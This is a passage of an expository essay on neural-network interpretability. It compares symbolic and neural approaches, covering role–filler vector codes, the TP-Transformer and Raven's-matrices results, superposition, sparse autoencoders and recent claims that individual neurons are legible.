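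He concludes that "a whole bunch of work is being done by the labels". In his view, interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, and a label does not establish that connection. A node called "tree" might not reliably track trees, and checking whether it does is the same job as checking a neuron that seems to respond to trees. He suggests that deep learning has an advantage, because its unlabelled parts do not give anyone a false sense of understanding.

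The argument is right about labels, but removing them takes away only one kind of interpretability. A reader who doesn't know what the letters stand for can still see that A affects E only through D, so if D is known, learning A makes no difference to the prediction for E. The reader can also predict the effect of an edit. For example, changing the numbers in P(E | D) won't change the predictions for A, B, C and D as long as E hasn't been observed. In Lipton's terms, the diagram is still small enough to simulate by hand.

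Labels can also be more closely connected to what they name than Wentworth allows. In an engineered system, the value for "season" might come from a calendar and the value for "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. If the sensor breaks, an engineer still knows what the value is supposed to measure and where to look for the fault. In a network trained end to end, nobody has connected the internal values to particular things in this way.

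### Size, structure and large programs

Several people who replied to Wentworth thought his title went too far. One compared the number of unlabelled parameters each method needs for the same task. If a probabilistic model needs 5 parameters and a deep network needs 5,000, the commenter wrote, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, one may still be less opaque than the other, but nobody can read either. The diagram is tiny by this measure, since 11 probabilities specify it if every variable has only two values (1 for A, 2 each for B, C and E, and 4 for D).

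If this reply is right, the ranking depends on the task. A symbolic or probabilistic model has a clear advantage when a task needs only a few variables, but that advantage loses its practical value as the number needed grows into the millions. The reply also suggests that comparing models on the same task would be fairer than the usual comparison between a five-node diagram and a network that recognises photographs.

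Another reply was that knowing a system's structure is useful even without knowing what most of its parts mean. A large Bayesian network, which is a diagram like Wentworth's with many more nodes, produces its answers by a known procedure that combines local constraints. If researchers found that an ordinary neural network was running this procedure on an enormous diagram, they would consider it great progress, even if they could not say what most of the nodes meant. With a Bayesian network, they know this from the start, and they also know what kinds of calculation it will not perform. The same reasoning supports structured neural representations, whose designers may know how the parts fit together without knowing what every part contains.

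A third group of counterexamples, very large programs that people can still work with, shows that size alone doesn't make a system unreadable. The Unity game engine contains a model of the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan contains a model of how light forms images, and GLEAMviz simulates the spread of epidemics. No one person may understand all of a program like this, but its developers can find the part they need, change it and usually predict the result.

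These programs are good evidence that large symbolic systems can be readable, but weaker evidence that symbolic AI can be. People designed them piece by piece, for subjects that already had a theory. When a learning algorithm writes the program, no programmer chooses the modules or gives the variables sensible names. Even in programs written by people, many bugs occur because a variable no longer represents what its name suggests.

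### Is the world to blame?

If large systems of every kind become hard to read, the cause may be how much knowledge they represent. A model that can predict the next word of any human text must in some way contain knowledge of what people write about, from chemistry to gossip. That much knowledge would probably be hard to survey in any format.

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) considers the hope that somebody could make AI safe by writing a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence. A commenter on the essay asked whether a fact like "tires are usually black" would be in the program's source code. If so, the code would need countless other such facts and would become "horrifically complicated and inscrutable", which is roughly what happened with Cyc. If not, the code must contain an algorithm that learns the fact. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the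 one used to train GPT-3, an early large language model that people call inscrutable because of what it learned.

Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He calls his essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". One result he relies on is a theorem Shane Legg proved in 2006.

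The theorem concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity K of a sequence or a program is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg showed that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. In other words, a predictor that can cope with every sequence up to some complexity must be about that complex itself.

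Let p be a predictor that always produces a prediction and can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. We can build a sequence s by running p at each step and writing down the opposite of the digit it predicts. Because p is wrong every time, it never learns s, so s must be more complex than n. A program that produces s needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for flipping digits, so K(s) is at most K(p) + c. Therefore K(p) + c is greater than n.

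This rules out a short program that can learn to predict everything. If n is large, p is too long for a person to work through, whether it consists of rules, weights or anything else. A sufficiently general predictor therefore cannot be simulatable, even if it is symbolic.

The theorem is about program length, so it does not show that capable systems must be opaque. A long program can still be readable if it has clear modules. Wyeth notes that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, but a system built for people to read need not be compressed that far. The proof also treats rules and weights alike, so it gives no reason to think that one is harder to read than the other at the same length.

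It also requires the predictor to learn all sequences up to a given complexity, including one constructed to defeat it, while useful systems only have to handle the sequences they are likely to be given. Some complex sequences are also easy to predict. A thousand random digits followed by endless zeros may need a long program to generate, but a predictor that always guesses zero will be right from the thousand-and-first digit onwards.

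Finally, the bound applies to the predictor's own program, not to what it stores while reading the sequence. A short learning algorithm can therefore accumulate a lot of complicated knowledge without contradicting Legg's theorem. Wyeth applies the theorem to a trained language model, which requires counting the trained weights as part of the program.

### Restricting how a system is built

A different defence of structure comes from software engineering. People who need a secure program usually restrict how they write it, because proving an arbitrary program safe afterwards is much harder. For example, no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. But if a programming language allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, every program in it stops, so nobody has to check them one by one.

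Simple statistical models offer guarantees of the same kind. In a linear model, if the weight on an input is positive, raising that input while the others stay the same always raises the prediction, even in regions where the model had no training data. One of Wentworth's commenters, who had trained a small network to approximate a physical system, reported that getting comparable guarantees from a sufficiently complex network took considerable effort.

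Guarantees like these do not require anyone to understand everything the system has learned, so the complexity of the world is less of an obstacle. A designer might, for instance, keep a system's goals separate from its knowledge and examine the goals even if the knowledge is too large to read. But the guarantee covers only the property the restriction was designed to secure. A program guaranteed to stop may still give the wrong answer, and another commenter on Wyeth's essay warned that a system with a transparent structure can still behave unpredictably, especially if it modifies itself.

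Restrictions also limit what a system can do. The language with fixed loops cannot express every program, and a linear model cannot fit every pattern. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* describes the same problem in networks that designers push towards sparse connections or symbolic programs. A gentle push leaves the networks about as messy as before, while a hard one removes the flexibility that made deep learning useful. Useful levels of sparsity also make training 100 to 1,000 times less compute-efficient. According to the essay, designers might still find a setting in between that makes a network usefully easier to interpret without severely limiting what it can do.

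## How can vectors hold symbolic structure, and how well do such systems perform?

Role–filler vectors restrict a network less than a rule language does. Designers decide how the parts of a structure combine into one vector, but the network can learn the parts themselves during training. The method began as a solution to the binding problem, which is easiest to see with numbers.

### The binding problem

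Suppose a network represents cats as (1, 2), chase as (0, 2) and dogs as (3, 1). If it represents a sentence by adding up its words, then:

cats + chase + dogs = (1, 2) + (0, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 5)

dogs + chase + cats = (3, 1) + (0, 2) + (1, 2) = (4, 5)

Both sentences get the same code, and so can two different images. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a red square next to a blue triangle. If a network adds the codes for "red", "square", "blue" and "triangle", it gets the same total as for a blue square next to a red triangle, so the total does not show which objects were in the picture.

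One solution is to use a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues object that the network would then need an independent vector for each pairing of a word with a position. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, it would need a million vectors, and nothing in the encoding would connect "cats as subject" with "cats as object".

Designers can also reserve a block of units for each position. NETtalk, the pronunciation network, received its text this way, with seven blocks for seven neighbouring letters, so it could hold seven letters precisely but no more. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, compared such blocks to the registers of a digital computer.

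### Tensor product representations

Smolensky's solution was to represent each position by a vector too, and to multiply each filler by its role. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is a table of every product of a number from f and a number from r. The entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. The code for a whole structure is the sum of the tables for its parts:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

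Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (1, 1), with the same vectors for cats and dogs as before. We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Total for "cats chase dogs" | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Total for "dogs chase cats" | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

The two sentences now have different codes. To find the subject, we use a key whose dot product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results. The key for the subject role is (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of "cats chase dogs" are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which give (1, 2), the vector for cats. The key for the object role is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

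Smolensky proved that this procedure, called unbinding, recovers every filler exactly if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors of two numbers allow at most two independent roles, so we would need role vectors of at least three numbers to include the verb.

There is also a quicker method, which uses the role vector itself as the key. It works perfectly, apart from a change of scale, if the role vectors are at right angles to one another. Otherwise other fillers leak into the answer. In the example, using the subject role (1, 0) as the key gives (4, 3), an equal mixture of cats and dogs. In general, the filler of role j intrudes on role i with a relative strength of

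(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ)

where the dots stand for dot products. Two roles with similar vectors are therefore easy to confuse.

Smolensky considered this acceptable because it lets a network of fixed size represent lists of any length, with accuracy that declines gradually instead of failing at a fixed limit. With random role vectors of 100 numbers each, the expected interference by his formula equals the strength of the correct filler at about 13 bindings. He thought this estimate was very conservative because many of the errors cancel out.

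Nesting is a more serious difficulty. In "Ann knows that cats chase dogs", the object of "knows" is a whole sentence, so the filler of the object role is already a table, and multiplying a table by another role adds a dimension. If each word is a vector of 100 numbers and each role a vector of 10, a word in a role takes up 1,000 numbers. One level deeper, it takes up 10,000, and at the fifth level, 10 million.

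### Holographic reduced representations

Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by giving every item and every structure a vector of the same length. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, did it with an operation called circular convolution. For a role c and a filler x with three numbers each, the bound vector t is:

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

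A tensor product would keep these nine products in a table, but convolution adds them in groups of three. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes this as projecting the table back to the original number of dimensions.

The compression loses information. If the role is (1, 2, 0) and the filler is (3, 1, 0), the bound vector is (3, 7, 2). Plate's method for recovering the filler, circular correlation, multiplies the role with the bound vector at each possible shift:

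y₀ = c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ = 17

y₁ = c₀t₁ + c₁t₂ + c₂t₀ = 11

y₂ = c₀t₂ + c₁t₀ + c₂t₁ = 8

The result, (17, 11, 8), is five times the filler plus an error of (2, 6, 8). Plate kept the errors small by using long vectors of random numbers with an average of zero, so that the unwanted products tend to cancel. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the vector's length, which he says is typically hundreds or thousands of numbers.

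Some noise always remains, so the system also needs a clean-up memory, a separate store with an exact copy of every vector the system might have to produce. The memory compares the noisy result with each copy and returns the closest. The compressed vector therefore only has to contain enough information to recognise an item, which is far less than it would take to rebuild one. Identifying three pairs of items from a stock of 1,024 takes slightly less than 60 bits, and Plate calculated that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably hold that much.

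Plate tested the method on a few short sentences, again using vectors of 512 numbers. "Mark ate the fish" is the sum of three vectors: one for eating, one that binds Mark to the role of eater, and one that binds the fish to the role of thing eaten. When Plate asked for the eater, the result had a similarity of 0.62 to Mark, 0.47 to John and 0.41 to Paul. John and Paul scored fairly high because he had built all three men's vectors partly from a shared "person" vector. When he asked what John ate in "John ate", which has no object, no stored item scored above 0.07, so the system could have reported that the role was empty.

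The vector for the whole sentence still has only 512 numbers, so it can fill a role in a larger sentence, such as "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Plate could extract the eater from this larger sentence in one step, but Mark then scored only 0.27, against 0.23 for Paul. Recovering the inner sentence first, cleaning it up and then extracting the eater is slower but more reliable. Deeper structures need either longer vectors or more clean-up.

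Capacity grows almost in proportion to length. For k pairs, m candidate items and an error probability of q, Plate's approximation for the length needed is

n = 4.5 × (k + 0.7) × ln(m / 30q⁴)

With 1,024 candidates and a 1% chance of error, three pairs need about 365 numbers and ten pairs about 1,060. But the clean-up can become slow. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) notes that binding vectors of length N takes time proportional to N log N, while Plate's original clean-up takes time proportional to N².

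Circular convolution also ignores the order of its inputs, so the agent of an object can look the same as the object of an agent. To fix this, Plate proposed using different role vectors for each verb or shuffling the numbers in one input before binding. Other methods in the family use exactly reversible binding. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, a May 2026 paper promoting one such method, argues that the noise that accumulates in Plate's method limits how deeply structures can be nested in practice.

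### A transformer with roles

The vectors in these codes can be learned, which matters because having to choose every vector by hand would limit the codes' use. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) builds role–filler binding into a transformer, which learns the vectors during training.

In an ordinary transformer, each attention head collects information from other positions in the input and passes it on as a vector. In the TP-Transformer, each head also produces a role vector and multiplies the collected information by it. The full tensor product of two 64-number vectors has 4,096 entries. To save space, Schlag and colleagues kept only the 64 on the diagonal, which are the products of numbers in matching positions. Smolensky's proof of exact recovery applies to the full tensor product, so it does not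 cover this version.

They tested the model on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of computer-generated problems in 56 categories, including algebra, calculus and probability. One problem asks for the first derivative of 13a² − 627434a + 11914106, and an answer counts only if every character is right. All the models in this comparison trained for a million steps:

| Model | Weights | Interpolation problems | Extrapolation problems |
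|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| Slightly smaller version | 43.0 million | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| Much smaller version | 30.0 million | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The interpolation problems resemble the training problems, while the extrapolation problems go beyond them. The full TP-Transformer did better than the ordinary transformer on both, but it also had 11% more weights. The slightly smaller version, which is closest in size to the ordinary transformer, was about one percentage point better on interpolation and more than one point worse on extrapolation. The much smaller version did almost as well as the ordinary transformer with about a third fewer weights, which is perhaps the best evidence that the roles helped.

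Microsoft Research's *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols* reported a much larger improvement, from 76% to 84%. But the 76% came from an earlier transformer with 30 million weights, trained for half a million steps, while the TP-Transformer that scored 84% was trained for 1.7 million. The ordinary transformer in the table reached nearly 80% with more weights and longer training than the earlier one, so the roles cannot account for the whole difference.

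These networks were small by current standards, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. But it shows that role vectors can be added to a transformer without making it less accurate. On this task, the structured network performed about as well as the ordinary one or slightly better, so its performance did not fall between those of symbolic AI and deep learning.

### Raven's matrices

Hersche and colleagues gave their system far more structure. They tested it on Raven's progressive matrices, an intelligence test in which each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver has to work out the rules that govern the rows and choose the missing picture from eight candidates. In the RAVEN dataset, a computer-generated version of the test, the rules concern the number, position, type, size and colour of simple shapes. For example, the third picture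 in a row may contain as many shapes as the first two combined.

The system has a learned part that processes the pictures and a fixed part that reasons about them. For the fixed part, Hersche and colleagues assigned a random vector of 512 numbers, each 1 or −1, to every value of every attribute. An object's vector is the product of the vectors for its type, size, colour and position, multiplied number by number. Multiplying by the same vector twice cancels it out, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. Unbinding a single object is therefore exact, since multiplying its vector by three of its attribute vectors leaves the fourth. The 5 types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions give 6,600 possible objects. A picture's vector is the sum of the vectors for the objects in it.

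The learned part is ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that turns a picture into a vector of the same kind. The system compares this vector with all 6,600 object vectors to estimate the probability of each type, size, colour and position.

The rules then become operations on vectors. The system represents the number 2 as a base vector e bound to itself, or e², and the number 3 as e³. Binding these two gives e⁵, the vector for 5, so one operation adds the numbers. If the result matches the third picture in each of the first two rows, the addition rule is probably correct, and the system applies it to the last row. It then picks the candidate closest to its prediction.

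Vectors make this reasoning much faster because the system can add up all the possible values of an attribute, weighted by their probabilities, and process them together. One rule about positions in a three-by-three arrangement of shapes has more than 260 million possible versions. Hersche and colleagues compared the vector method with a symbolic search through such possibilities on 2,000 puzzles with this arrangement, giving both methods the correct attributes. The search solved 97.50% of the puzzles in 10.7 days. The vector method solved 96.89% in 63 minutes, which was 244 times faster. A version of the search restricted to 10.8 hours was less accurate than the vector method.

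Working from the pictures, the vector system averaged 87.7% on RAVEN, 0.5 percentage points higher than SCL, a purely neural model, and 27.4 points higher than PrAE, a neurosymbolic model that uses the restricted search. But RAVEN is flawed because each wrong candidate differs from the right one in a single attribute, so a model can often find the answer without looking at the puzzle, by choosing the most common value of each attribute among the candidates. A corrected dataset, I-RAVEN, removes this shortcut, and most earlier deep-learning models score below 50% on it. The vector system scored 88.1%, 4.2 points above SCL and 17.0 above PrAE. It could not have used the shortcut, because it predicts the missing picture before it compares the candidates.

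On this task, the structured system did better than both kinds of competing system. But it had a lot of help from its designers, who wrote the possible rules into the fixed part, told the system which rule was correct for each attribute during training, and trained a separate model for each of the seven picture layouts. PrAE also had built-in rules but scored low, so such help is not enough by itself. The comparison with SCL mostly shows how useful it is to know a test's rules in advance.

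The system also had trouble with new combinations of attribute values. When Hersche and colleagues left some combinations out of the training pictures, the image network failed to recognise objects that had them. A different code, which partly adds the attribute vectors instead of only multiplying them, raised its accuracy on such objects to at most 72%. This bears on the old argument about systematicity, because a network will not necessarily learn to produce both "red triangle" and "blue triangle" just because its code can express them equally easily. The system had much less difficulty with known objects in new groupings, and it handled unfamiliar pairings of an attribute with a rule far better than two earlier neural models.

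### Reasoning models on the same puzzles

*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero and colleagues, 2025) compares two large reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, with ARLC, a specialised system that reasons with vector symbolic codes. Large reasoning models are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. All three systems received the puzzles as lists of attribute values rather than pictures. The harder test, I-RAVEN-X, has longer rows and a wider range of values. Camposampiero and colleagues also added irrelevant attributes and replaced definite values with probabilities to imitate uncertain vision.

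| System | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ARLC | 98.6% | 88.0% |
| o3-mini | 86.6% | 17.0% |
| R1 | 80.6% | 23.2% |

Guessing among eight candidates would score 12.5%, so o3-mini was close to chance on the harder test, even though it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning. ARLC's advantage is large, but the test suited it because its vectors are designed to carry probabilities, whereas the language models had to read the probabilities as text and calculate with them. The two language models also date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

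Later tests show rapid but uneven progress. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 140 RAVEN puzzles as images and 200 similar puzzles made of letters and other characters. On the multiple-choice text puzzles, GPT-5 scored 54.0% and Grok 4 Fast 69.0%, while nine human volunteers averaged 43.0%. The models did worse on images than on text, whereas people did better on images, averaging 81.4% on RAVEN in an earlier study. In their failures, the models sometimes described shapes that were not there, or missed a simple rule in favour of a complicated idea such as a "symmetry grid".

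*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested newer models on a broader set of visual puzzles, including matrices, rotations and three-dimensional shapes. On the abstract puzzles, 17 older or smaller models averaged 26.8%. The three most advanced, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged between 41.3% and 70.9%, still below people. These scores are not directly comparable with the vector system's 88.1% on I-RAVEN, because the puzzles are different and the general models had no special training on them. The vector system also cannot attempt rotation puzzles or anything else outside its list of rules.

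The vector system's failures are also easier to diagnose. Hersche and colleagues could give the reasoning part the correct attributes and measure its errors separately from those of the image network. For a similar test of general models, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked each one to describe a puzzle before solving it, and checked the description. The strongest models still got about 9% to 12% of the answers wrong when their descriptions were correct, which suggests that poor vision was not their only problem. But this is weaker evidence than a direct test of the reasoning part, because a model may use visual information that it leaves out of its description.

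### What a person can read

Plate's method works best when the numbers in a vector are random, so a person can't interpret the individual numbers in the vector for "Mark". But someone with the role vectors and the clean-up memory can ask who the eater is and get a name, with a score for how clear the result was.

These systems can also compare two structures without decoding either. In Plate's experiment, "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.71 to "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 to "The fish saw John", which has exactly the same words as the first sentence. So the vectors reflect who did what as well as which words occur.

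In the Raven's system, a person can read the probability of each attribute value, the rule the system ranks as most likely and the picture it predicts, which is much more than SCL offers. A person can also trace an error in the reasoning to a particular rule. But the image network is as opaque as any other, and its labels are less reliable than they look, because full training rewards correct answers and correct rules without directly testing whether the vector labelled "triangle" represents triangles.

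This works only if the role vectors are known. If someone has the table for "cats chase dogs", with rows of 4, 3 and 3, 1, and guesses that the roles are (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, they will read the object correctly as (3, 1), or dogs. But they will read the subject as (4, 3), which could be the vector for lions. The table is consistent with both readings. More sentences would narrow the possibilities, because "cats" should have the same vector wherever it appears, but the roles would still be unlabeled.

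Schlag and colleagues faced this problem with the TP-Transformer because it learned its roles in training. They collected one attention head's role vectors from 128 arithmetic problems and clustered them into 20 groups. They inspected the groups and found that some contained digits from the numerators of fractions and others contained digits from the denominators. When a fraction was itself in the denominator of a larger fraction, the head swapped the numerator and denominator, as in rewriting division by a fraction as multiplication.

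This finding is impressive, but it covers only part of what one head does on one kind of problem, and people chose the names by looking at examples. Microsoft Research described such models as "not completely opaque" and the interpretations as initial steps in a long process. The researchers knew from the design that each head would multiply a filler by a role, which gave them a good place to look. They still had to work out what each role meant, much as people do when studying an ordinary transformer. McCoy and colleagues have since found tensor products in ordinary transformers, though nobody built them in.

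## How opaque and unstructured are ordinary neural networks?

If ordinary transformers contain role–filler codes that nobody designed, they may not belong at the unstructured end of the scale. Researchers also dispute whether they belong at the opaque end. For years, a major reason to think that people could not read a network part by part was that individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had misunderstood those neurons.

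### Mixed neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active cannot tell which of the two is in the picture.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as whether a photograph contains a car. Suppose a network has to store three features in two neurons and gives each feature a direction:

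car = (1, 0)

cat = (−0.5, 0.87)

dog = (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a feature, the network takes the dot product of the neurons' activity with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. If the picture contains only a car, the activity is (1, 0). The test for a car gives 1, and the tests for a cat and a dog give −0.5, which becomes 0, so all three answers are right. If the picture contains a car and a cat, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for both give about 0.5, half the correct value. This is the interference that Smolensky calculated for role vectors that are not at right angles. It does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs, because two features will then rarely appear together.

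Neither neuron in this example responds to only one feature. The first neuron's activity changes for all three features, and the second's goes up for cats and down for dogs. The mixtures are also arbitrary, since the network would work equally well if all three directions were rotated by the same angle. If real networks store features like this, studying neurons one at a time won't reveal them.

But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if two neurons represent cat as (1, 1) and car as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only two features and their directions are at right angles. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 therefore does not prove that the network represented more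 features than it had neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who accepted superposition needed a way to separate the overlapping features. Their usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to copy the first network's activity by way of a much longer list of numbers. For an activity vector x, it calculates a list of feature scores f and then a copy x̂:

f = max(0, Ax + a)

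x̂ = Bf + b

Training adjusts A, a, B and b to make the following total as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is large if the copy is poor. The second grows with the feature scores, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero for any one input, with a strength set by λ. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. McCoy and colleagues recall a well-known case in which researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model. When the researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

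A sparse autoencoder gives a network something like the labelled parts of a structured representation without retraining the network. However, it provides only an imperfect copy of the network's activations, and a plain list of active features does not record how they fit together, which is the binding problem. Researchers also disagree about how useful the features are for controlling a model. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford University's website, cites both AxBench, which found that even simple methods steer language models better than sparse autoencoders, and a reply arguing that sparse autoencoders can do better than the simple methods.

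### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that a network's own neurons are legible and that researchers can study them directly.

Cammarata now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage. He also revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. On re-examination, no later neuron reads that combination,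 and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for this.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, a network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He blames this on problems with the network's design and on weak tools. When he added newer design changes that help deep layers learn, and kept the network's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

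Cammarata's most informative experiment varied the size of the network. If superposition caused the mixtures, a smaller network would have to overlap more features, and its neurons should be harder to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. Where a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, a larger one has several, each for a particular kind. This is good evidence against superposition in these networks, because the smaller ones could easily have turned out less legible. But an image classifier learns from categories that people have named, and its last layer comes just before the answer, so that layer is perhaps the most likely place to find neurons that match human concepts.

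Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones as it learns. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the inputs share a neuron, but the neuron is still hard to label, because someone who had seen only its early responses and called it the "iy" neuron would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

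### How many neurons have one job?

Two results from 2023 had made language models look almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata recounts that Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

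Cammarata's new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model. The audits count the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately, calling each side a pole. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and roughly another 7% have two related functions. About 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

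The change from 1.7% to 90% matters, but several things changed between the two figures. The newer figure comes from a different model, better tools and a looser criterion, which counts a neuron as having one main role even if it also responds to related things. The result also depends on the cutoff below which weak responses are ignored. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it responds more weakly to subjects including other voyages and steam engines. Another responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people around him.

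Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool had looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata then noticed that the neuron often became active when the next word was "boat". He sees any single score for how clean a network is as a rough guide, and included one mainly because early readers felt lost without it.

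### Predicting a neuron from its description

A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks.

They first tested how much of the activity matters by switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert subnetworks each time the model ran. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Someone interpreting the model can therefore focus on strong activations and still see most of what a neuron contributes.

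AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This is a fairly easy test. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, but a description that mentioned only Colorado would still distinguish most of the passages that activate it from random ones.

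Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in a harder way. They switched off a neuron, which made the model worse, and then supplied the activity that the neuron's description predicted. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. The descriptions therefore capture most of the effect of strong activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 becomes active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about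 1% of the time or less.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. The simple corrections that Drexler hoped for may each require many coordinated changes in an ordinary network, even one with readable neurons.

### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Critics quickly objected to Cammarata's essay. According to the same digest of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed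 the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

The companion paper, which appeared about four weeks after the essay, makes "hunch" a less accurate description. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because people can name a neuron without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cyc had the same limitation, even though people could read each of its assertions. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

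### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy and colleagues ask whether the vector for a whole list or sentence follows a role–filler pattern. Their simplest example is a small network that reverses lists of letters, such as turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder converts the list into one vector. A decoder receives only that vector and writes out the reversed list, so the vector must contain every letter and its position.

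The method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of roles. For example, a letter's role might be the number of letters before it and the number after it, which makes Q (0, 2) and Z (2, 0) in Q M Z.
2. Fit an equation that multiplies each filler by its role, adds the results and then stretches, rotates and shifts the total: W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
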